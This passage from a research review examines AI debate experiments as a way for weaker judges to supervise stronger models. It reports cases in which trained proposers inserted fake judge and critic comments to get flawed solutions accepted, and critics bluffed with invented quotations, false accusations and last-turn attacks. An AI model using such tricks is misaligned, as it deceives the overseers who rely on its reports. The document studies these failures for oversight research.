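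Debaters can supply the information a judge lacks by quoting the hidden passage, since a judge who hasn't read a story can still understand any sentence from it. Quoting a line of a proof does little for a judge who lacks the ability to understand the proof. Verified quotations also give the judge reliable facts, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that supervisors of more capable systems will have anything equivalent. An error rate measured with a hidden passage therefore largely leaves out failures in which the honest debater gives the right explanation and the judge can't follow it.

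### Finding evidence or refuting arguments

Hiding the passage can also limit what these debates show about obfuscated arguments. A single quotation may be enough to refute the false answer, in which case the debate mainly measures whether the honest debater can find that quotation.

One of Parrish and colleagues' questions asks about the main concern of an alien ship carrying a group of humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the false one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. In the first round, the writers on both sides quoted the machine's remark that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged, which fits either answer. In the second round, the writer arguing against the bounty hunter answer quoted another line, in which the machine tells the humans that its masters only want to question and examine them.

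Several results suggest that finding such lines accounts for much of debate's success on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only quotations and least accurately when it saw only arguments. The arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. In a survey of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

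More rounds didn't help either. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. If debate helped judges mainly through refutation, accuracy should rise once the debaters can answer each other.

Arnesen and colleagues tested refutation more directly with what they call double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees what the other has written. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge seeing both sides, even when the two sides didn't respond to each other.

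Some evidence points the other way. Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers said they could answer from only one or two sentences, to avoid debates that a single quotation would settle. Human debaters quoted less of the story per round than human consultants did, yet judges of debates were more accurate. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. Refutation, or at least the threat of it, may therefore matter more for human debaters than for the models of that period.

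### When the answer depends on the whole story

Questions that require inference from many parts of a story should be a harder test. Khan and colleagues labeled the causes of human judges' errors, as Michael and colleagues had done. In 67% of the wrongly decided debates, the honest debater chose poor quotations. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. Michael and colleagues assigned a similar label to only 4% of their wrongly decided debates, or one debate.

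These figures put a rough upper limit on how often obfuscation could have mattered. When the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, the story often contained a better one, so there was a flaw that could have been found and shown. The errors that look most like obfuscation are those where the answer was implicit or hard to demonstrate. These make up at most 40% of errors, assuming no debate had both labels. With a 12% error rate, that is about 5% of all debates.

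The error labels do not show how often debate fails on questions with implicit answers, because the researchers labeled only the debates that judges got wrong. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and implicit answers contributed to 14% of those errors, or about 1.7% of all debates. If 5% of the questions had implicit answers, judges got about a third of them wrong. If 20% did, judges got about 8% of them wrong, which is below their overall error rate. QuALITY rates how much of the text each question requires, so an experimenter could calculate a separate error rate for questions that depend on more of the story.

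A high error rate on those questions would not be evidence of obfuscated arguments. A debater who has read the whole story may know why the false answer is wrong but have no short quotation that proves it. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. This is unlikely with a story of about 7,000 tokens, because both debaters have the full text and can reread it to check a disputed claim. Most claims can be traced back to the same few pages, so the dishonest debater can't keep adding levels of undecidable claims as they could in the example from formal logic.

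Michael and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. They point out that Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in a different setting, physics debates in which debaters had no text to quote and the judge could not question them. Although human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study revealed an average of only 3.5% of the text, they doubt that every kind of knowledge can be conveyed as briefly as an answer about a story. There may be no short extract that would let a judge check an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from a very large number of examples.

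## Science questions validated by experts

Science questions test whether debaters can lead a judge to the right answer when the judge lacks the necessary background, which reading comprehension questions mostly don't test. Michael and colleagues cautioned that debate might work differently on questions that draw on large bodies of scientific knowledge. They also noted that their judges began with no strong opinion, so they had not tested debate on people who already believed something false.

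### How GPQA was built

The best-known set of such questions is GPQA, which Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023 for experiments in which people supervise systems that know more than they do. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers held doctorates in their subject or were working toward one, and they explained the right answer to each question. Another expert in the same field answered and criticized the question, the writer revised it, and a further expert answered the revised version.

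Three non-experts then tried each question. They were also highly educated, but in other fields, so a physicist might get an organic chemistry problem. They could search the web freely but could not use AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. Question writers earned bonuses when experts answered correctly and when non-experts answered incorrectly.

Rein and colleagues collected 546 questions and used the answers to select two smaller sets.

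| Set | Questions | Rule for keeping a question | Experts' accuracy | Non-experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 546 | None | 65% | 34% |
| Main | 448 | At least one of two experts agrees with the key, and at most two of three non-experts get it right | 72% | 30% |
| Diamond | 198 | Both experts agree with the key, and at most one of three non-experts gets it right | 81% | 22% |

An expert who answered wrongly could sometimes still count as agreeing if they recognized their mistake after reading the writer's explanation, so the experts' accuracy on the Diamond set is below 100%. The non-experts' accuracy on that set is below the 25% that guessing would give, partly because the rule removes the questions they got right. The first row is the fairest measure of the gap between the two groups.

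### What the selection rule favors

The rule about non-experts keeps the questions hard for a judge. If a clever non-expert can't find the answer in half an hour with a search engine, a judge is unlikely to know it before the debate starts.

To meet the rule about experts, a question must have an answer that a specialist who didn't write it can reach alone in one sitting, or at least accept after reading a short explanation. Questions that divide a field tend to drop out, and nobody would submit one that takes a year of laboratory work to settle. The remaining questions probably have answers with a short justification, such as a calculation of a few steps or a known property of a molecule. An honest debater who knows the subject can then usually explain in a paragraph what is wrong with a false answer.

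That paragraph may still be useless to a judge who doesn't know its terms. GPQA is therefore a good test of whether debaters can explain a specialist's reasoning to an outsider. It is poorly suited to finding obfuscated arguments, because the rule favors questions on which a specialist could find the flaw.

### Models that already know the answers

Today's models are far more accurate on GPQA than the debaters of 2024 were. In late 2025, Google and OpenAI reported scores of about 92% on the Diamond set for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and both companies have since released stronger models. In a debate between current models, both the honest and the dishonest debater can almost always tell which answer is right, so the debaters' ignorance should now rarely cause wrong verdicts.

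A suitable judge is hard to find. If a model with 92% accuracy judges debates on all 198 Diamond questions, a debate could correct it on only about 16 of them. An experimenter can instead use a much weaker model, which may not be able to follow the arguments, or hire people, who don't know the answers but are slow and expensive.

### Debates before people who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used both human and AI judges and hid no text from either. They put together 100 pairs of claims, ten for each of ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and 3D-printed organs. They took each true claim from a specialist source, such as NASA's material on exoplanets, and wrote a false one of similar length and detail. No expert in the subject checked the pairs, so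 the answer key is less reliable than GPQA's.

Each pair also corresponds to a broader belief. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false claim is that the government funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false claim. Carro and colleagues asked participants about the broader belief first and balanced the groups so that roughly half held the wrong one.

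Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Of the 507 human judges in the study, 92 took part in the basic version. They chose a claim and rated their confidence, read one debate, and then answered the question again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

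The improvement is evidence that debate can change mistaken minds, since 19 judges switched from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong. But the final error rate was still poor, at 42% of debates. With 92 judges, the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 53%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The judges in the debate group also happened to start below 50% accuracy, so more than half of their gain only brought them up to what guessing would achieve. They finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but chance could produce a gap that size in groups this small.

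Obfuscation probably doesn't explain so many errors. In the debate on supersonic flight, the honest debater refuted the claim that supersonic passenger aircraft didn't exist by pointing out in its first turn that Concorde, a British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater maintained that research had failed to produce a reliable supersonic airliner. Carro and colleagues had told participants not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between two confident assertions. Debaters in the story experiments could settle such disputes with a verified quotation, but these debaters had no equivalent.

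The judges' confidence helped only somewhat to identify reliable verdicts. When Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with others who had read debates before a group discussion, 61.3% of verdicts were right. That figure was 75% among the 28% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85.

Combining judges' votes helped more. Carro and colleagues put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing to what they had gained by reading it.

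### Why an error rate depends on what judges believed before

Most experiments estimate what judges know by asking them, or similar judges, the same questions in a separate session without a debate. Asking each judge before and after the same debate also shows who changed their mind and in which direction. An unchanged error rate could mean that no judge changed their answer, or that debate corrected as many judges as it misled. However, judges who have committed to an answer before the debate may be slower to give it up.

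In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used the method on COVID-19, a subject people feel more strongly about. They selected 121 true-or-false claims from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. One claim is that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued for three rounds using reference sources, and the judges could question them.

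Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over the same number of consultancies. Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The 4.7-point advantage for debate among skeptics was not statistically significant.

The debate error was 30%, against 42% in the study by Carro and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the judges' initial answers rather than from the reference sources or the judges' questions. The counts of judges who changed their answers allow separate error rates to be calculated for those who began right and those who began wrong. Rahman and colleagues give these counts by group, and the table uses the counts for their mainstream judges.

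| | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues (mainstream judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Debates judged | 92 | 232 |
| Right before the debate | 41% | 64% |
| Wrong afterwards, among those who began right | 11% | 13% |
| Wrong afterwards, among those who began wrong | 65% | 57% |
| Wrong afterwards, overall | 42% | 29% |

The two studies used different debaters, subjects and rules, but their error rates are similar when judges who began with the right answer and judges who began with the wrong one are counted separately. If the same share of the mainstream judges had begun with the right answer as in the other study, and they had changed their minds at the same rates, their error rate would have been about 39% instead of 29%. The judges' different starting points therefore account for most of the gap between the two overall error rates.

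In general, if b is the share of judges who begin with the wrong answer, the debate error is:

debate error = b × (error among those who began wrong) + (1 − b) × (error among those who began right)

With the rates from Carro and colleagues, the error rate is about 21% when b, the share of judges who start with the wrong answer, is one fifth, and about 54% when it is four fifths. So an experimenter can report a high or low error rate for the same debates by choosing different judges. Nobody can measure b for target questions, because that would require knowing the right answers. It could well be high on questions with surprising answers.

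The belief that matters is the judge's belief about the specific claim. Carro and colleagues wrote their claims so that a judge's broader belief would predict this one, and it predicted it well. Before the debate, 62% of judges with the right broader belief chose the right claim, compared with 20% of the others. Afterwards, 30% of the first group and 56% of the second were wrong. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, skeptics were almost as accurate before the debate as judges with mainstream views, and the two groups' error rates afterwards were 31% and 29%. So recruiting judges with different attitudes to a subject does not guarantee that they will start with different answers.

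Rahman and colleagues also sorted judges by their initial confidence. Debate led 61.5% of those who began wrong with low confidence to the right answer, but only 33.3% of those who began wrong with high confidence. Few judges were confidently wrong, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that an error rate measured with undecided judges will be too low for judges who are confident in a wrong answer.

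Judges also overestimated how much they had learned. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, which is clearly better than their 0.335 after consultancy but only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50% confidence.

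### AI judges with and without beliefs of their own

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same 100 pairs of claims and showed them each debate in both orders. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, the results varied widely.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
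| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No (p = 0.068) |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

The AI models were mostly more accurate judges than the humans, despite the study's title. All six were right more often before reading a debate than the human judges were after one, but reading debates generally didn't improve their accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information, and the stronger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. The three small models they tested, including Gemma, became less accurate after debates, which fits Kenton and colleagues' earlier finding that debate can reduce the accuracy of a judge much weaker than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit on code and logic tasks when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right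 answers from wrong ones.

To imitate people with prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told the AI judges to hold either the right or the wrong broader belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it was told the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it was told the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the wrong belief rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges were told to answer from their assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A low score may therefore reflect a judge following instructions more than being persuaded.

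Using panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels that combined different models and personas. Averaging the verdicts of several copies of one judge may therefore make the error rate more stable without correcting a mistake the copies share.

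Rahman and colleagues had better results with simulated people. Their AI judges were 78.5% accurate with human-like personas and 69.8% accurate without them, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The two studies conflict on whether assigned beliefs make an AI judge better or worse, so neither kind of simulation can yet reliably replace real people with their own beliefs.

### When the judge knows what the model thinks

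In both studies, the experimenters assigned the debaters' sides, so judges couldn't do well by trusting the AI. In practice, a supervisor will often know which answer the model prefers and have good reason to think it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge under those conditions. One of their procedures resembles a debate without rebuttals, though they did not run full debates.

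In one study, 192 people answered questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time, and were told that the model was usually but not always right. All of them could converse freely with the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's longer answers online and became more confident in those answers, even when they were false.

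Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the data from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment to understand why the AI assistant had helped. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues propose that many participants succeeded by answering from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, and its benefit shrinks as models improve.

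When measuring debate error with open roles, an important baseline is therefore the error rate of a judge who always accepts the model's answer without reading any arguments. On Recchia and colleagues' questions, that rate would be 25%.

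## Mathematics, code and logic puzzles with automatic checking

On some tasks, a program can check any answer a model gives. A proposer can then write its own solution, which will sometimes be wrong, so the experimenter doesn't have to supply a false answer for someone to defend. The judge can see the whole problem and solution, so debate has to make up for the judge's lack of ability rather than a lack of information. Checking also takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training, which shows whether the judge stays as reliable once the debaters learn how to win.

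### Three kinds of checker

Each mathematics problem has a reference answer. Each solution must end with a final answer in a fixed format, and a program compares that answer with the reference. The program does not check the reasoning.

For programming problems, the checker is a test suite that runs the submitted program on inputs the proposer hasn't seen and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It misses bugs that affect none of the tested inputs, and a defective test can fail a correct program. Elasky and colleagues used CodeContests+, a collection of competitive programming problems with tests written by a language model to catch more incorrect programs and fail fewer correct ones. They drew 1,000 problems and dropped those that timed out, leaving 976.

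Each logic puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows several pairs of colored grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The checker compares the result with a hidden solution grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Elasky and colleagues used the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set.

Faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right number in a math problem, because two mistakes may cancel out or the answer may be easy to guess. It is less likely to produce a program that passes every test or a puzzle grid with every cell correct.

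### Training on mathematics problems

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

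The judge read each solution and critique and gave eight independent verdicts. If six favored the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The critic's reward therefore rose with each verdict against the solution, even when the solution was correct. The proposer and critic could both reason privately before writing.

For comparison, the researchers also trained one version of the model without a critic and another directly on the reference answers. The second version shows roughly what training with a judge that never erred could achieve.

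| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate peaked higher than the other method that used a judge. They call this estimate overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate is based on three training runs without a critic and four with one.

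Accuracy held up after its peak with a critic but declined without one, which matters more than the two-point gain. A supervisor without the reference answers would not have known when to stop training, and would probably have continued too long and ended up with accuracy below 72.6%.

The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also fell steadily without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer with one.

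### How the proposer fooled the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of the published examples is a counting problem. A boss delivers letters numbered 1 to 9 in order, placing each on top of a pile, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. The task is to count the different orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch.

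The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrived next and was typed first. It counted the possible sets of leftover letters from 1 to 7 and answered 2^7 = 128. It then added notes in which an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge called the logic clean. The real judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted it.

An opponent could have exposed the mistake in one sentence by pointing out that letter 9 may already have been typed before lunch, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent from it, which gives k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all the possible sets of leftover letters gives 704.

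In the debate runs, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't show the other tricks. The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, and the judge found these objections convincing. The critic also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won it an occasional vote but seldom a majority.

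The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a solution earned little reward. An objection from a critic trained this way is weak evidence that something is wrong, so the judge has to assess the objection itself.

### How the critic fooled the judge

Adding a critic creates a second way for training to corrupt the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They used the word limit mentioned earlier and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

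The limit was not enough once the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals for emphasis. The judge could have checked the quotations against the solution, but it was easily swayed. In many of the story debates, a program verified quotations for the judge, so a critic there could not have passed off invented ones.

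When the proposer could reply to the critique, the weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated more slowly, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge. The proposer, too, resorted to capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

The researchers also tested whether rewarding the critic for the truth would make it useful. Trained on fixed solutions with the reference answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade. Either would cause wrong verdicts even when the critic can tell whether a solution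 is right.

In a concurrent experiment that they discuss, the judge increasingly rejected right answers because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. The debaters were copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the critic always spoke last. In a longer version of the debate, where each side spoke twice, the critic even began by agreeing that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Even so, the proposer's answers kept becoming more accurate.

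Kenton and colleagues note that the debaters in that experiment could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why the other team restricted the models' private reasoning. The two experiments also used different models and rules, so it is hard to say which difference protected the judge in only one of them.

### Why the error rate changes during training

The proposer improved even though the judge got worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, explains that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. A proposer can learn from a judge who rejects most right answers, as long as that judge rejects a larger share of wrong ones.

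The table shows a made-up example in which 90% of the proposer's answers are right throughout.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 20% | 5% |
| Verdict error | 20% | 72.5% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The verdict error more than triples, but an accepted answer is as likely to be correct as before, because the judge is still four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If the proposer had instead learned to fool the judge, the verdict error might have risen much less while accepted answers became far less likely to be correct.

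An error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the error rate afterwards. Training rewards any argument that wins, including those that exploit the judge's mistakes, so mistakes that were rare at first can become common. The rate can also change even if the judge stays the same, because as the proposer improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, and the remaining errors are likely to be on harder problems.

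Tricks that exploit a judge may also carry over easily to new problems, so a model could learn one from a few problems and use it everywhere. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the model that learned from reference answers did noticeably worse on unfamiliar problems than on those it had practiced. The gap in reward was smaller for the model that learned from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

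An experimenter should therefore treat the untrained model's figures as only a starting point, and measure false acceptance and false rejection separately, at several stages of training, and on problems the model hasn't practiced.

### Imitating training by selection

Training runs are expensive and hard to repeat, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment tried best-of-n selection instead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered yes or no to whether each solution was right, and the probability it assigned to "yes" became the solution's score.

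Best-of-n selection draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing n imitates further training, because it favors whatever the judge likes. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the chance of selecting the one ranked r is:

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10. The same method can select the critiques that lower a solution's score the most. The experimenter can therefore put more pressure on the proposer or the critic separately, without generating new solutions or critiques.

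The main experiments covered 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2; and miniF2F-Lean, a set of mathematical theorems to prove in a formal language. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time.

When they selected programs using the judge's score alone, stronger selection raised the judge's scores but lowered the programs' accuracy. Adding a critique removed this failure, which Kenton and colleagues also saw in training without a critic. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the judge's score was a better guide to accuracy, and selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

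Some of these gains might have come from using more text, so the researchers also gave the proposer as much extra text to reason in as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on formal proofs.

Overall, selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy compared with using ordinary critiques from a model told to find flaws. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues concluded from preliminary training runs that training the critic and proposer together is essential, because critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic.

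The two results may be compatible. Selection can find only what is among the 50 solutions, whereas training can develop a trick that the original model would almost never have produced, such as impersonating the judge, and carry it from one question to the next. An untrained critic may be good enough against a proposer under mild pressure but not against one trained for thousands of steps. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic might help only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. Its experiments used so few questions that they could also have missed a small benefit.

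The critics had no private reasoning, so they had to work out their objections in front of the judge. They often raised and withdrew several before finding a real flaw, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Some of the judge's mistakes may therefore reflect this disadvantage more than the critics' understanding of the problem.

### When a critic helps with code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues paired stronger debaters with weaker judges from the same model family and compared debate with open consultancy. They did not train any models. The critic was allowed to agree with the proposer, so it had no incentive to invent objections to a solution it assessed as correct.

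| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
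| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while false rejections stayed about the same. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed or a grid that broke the proposed rule.

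Debate's benefit depended on whether the critic could classify solutions as right or wrong more accurately than the judge could by reading the solution alone. The critic was slightly worse at this than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing, and better by only 0.7 points in the last pairing. The difference in problem-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain where debate helped. It was 13 points in the last pairing, where debate made no difference, and only 8.5 points in the first, where debate helped a great deal.

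When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. An error rate measured on such tasks therefore depends heavily on how often the critic is wrong, and a judge who follows a poor critic will do no better than the critic.

Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts to see whether judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves. In the pairings where debate helped, 91% to 100% of these judges did so in debates. In the gpt-oss pairing, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, as the judge tended to summarize what the critic said instead of testing it. The judge in the last pairing also checked less often in debates.

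Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate needs both a critic that classifies better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. They don't treat this explanation as established because it rests on only five pairings. Neither condition held in either of the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. They recommend testing the critic against the judge before relying on debate, but that test requires an answer key.

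A critic can also make a judge more lenient. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject solutions to puzzles that it couldn't solve itself. Compared with seeing only the solution, reading the critic's opening assessment made it accept correct solutions 33.3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 8.5 percentage points more often. The lower false acceptance rates above come from a different comparison, between full debate and consultancy.

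How much debate helped depended heavily on the judge and its instructions. In the first pairing, the researchers replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters and also tried a simpler prompt.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy macro-F1 | Debate macro-F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
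| Larger judge, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate's score barely changed, but its advantage shrank because the judge became better at assessing solutions without a critic. The original prompt had told the judge to be skeptical of the proposer, and the smaller judge sometimes responded by inventing counterexamples to correct programs. A large improvement over consultancy can therefore mean that consultancy went badly, so an experimenter should report the debate error as well as the improvement.

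Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening assessment reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Rebuttals did help in Kenton and colleagues' experiments with a weakened judge, where the critic had learned to bluff and a reply gave the proposer a chance to expose the bluff. Elasky and colleagues' critics had not trained against the judge, so a rebuttal had less to correct.

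### What final-answer scoring leaves out

Elasky and colleagues also considered mathematics problems but dropped them after pilot debates. In one, the proposer argued that the answer to a problem about 25 students and some candies was 300, and the critic endorsed both the reasoning and the arithmetic. The official answer is different, so an automatic checker would catch this failure. In another, the proposer claimed without proof that a certain sequence was the best possible one, and the critic accepted the claim. The final answer was right, so a checker that compares only final answers would count the debate as a success, even though neither debater had proved the most important step.

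The opposite problem arises when the critic finds a real flaw. A flawed argument can still reach the right answer, so the judge can't infer from the flaw alone which verdict the checker will count as correct. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may then have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming that a step is wrong. The debate about counting primes avoids this problem because a false total requires a false count for at least one half of the range.

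One of their transcripts shows a judge in this position. The problem gives two sums that add up to 8 and asks for the smallest possible value of their product. The proposer found a lower limit for one of the sums, assumed the sum could reach it, and got an answer of about 15.86. The critic pointed out that the sum can't reach that limit. The judge confirmed this, then tried at length to find the true minimum and gave up. It rejected the solution, reasoning that one wrong step made the whole derivation wrong.

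The verdict was correct, since the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. But the judge had shown only that the argument was faulty. If a similar mistake had led to the right number, the same reasoning would have led the judge to reject a correct answer.

Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning can distort the error rate in both directions. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions have the right final answer, but 70 of those rest on faulty reasoning. A judge who accepts every sound argument and rejects every faulty one would disagree with the checker 70 times, for an apparent error rate of 7%. A judge who missed the faults in those 70 solutions but judged the rest correctly would appear to make no mistakes. The first judge is clearly better for a supervisor who intends to rely on the reasoning.

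A judge's instructions can add to the mismatch. Kenton and colleagues told their judges to reject any solution that used an advanced theorem without proving it. The checker would still mark such a solution right if its final answer was correct, so a judge who followed the instruction would appear to have made an error.

A judge can also reach the right verdict from a wrong critique. In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming examples, the proposer's program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point on a branching network. The critic tested the formula on the simplest branching case, a center with two neighbors, and said the walk takes 4 steps on average while the formula gives 6. The judge became almost certain that the program was wrong.

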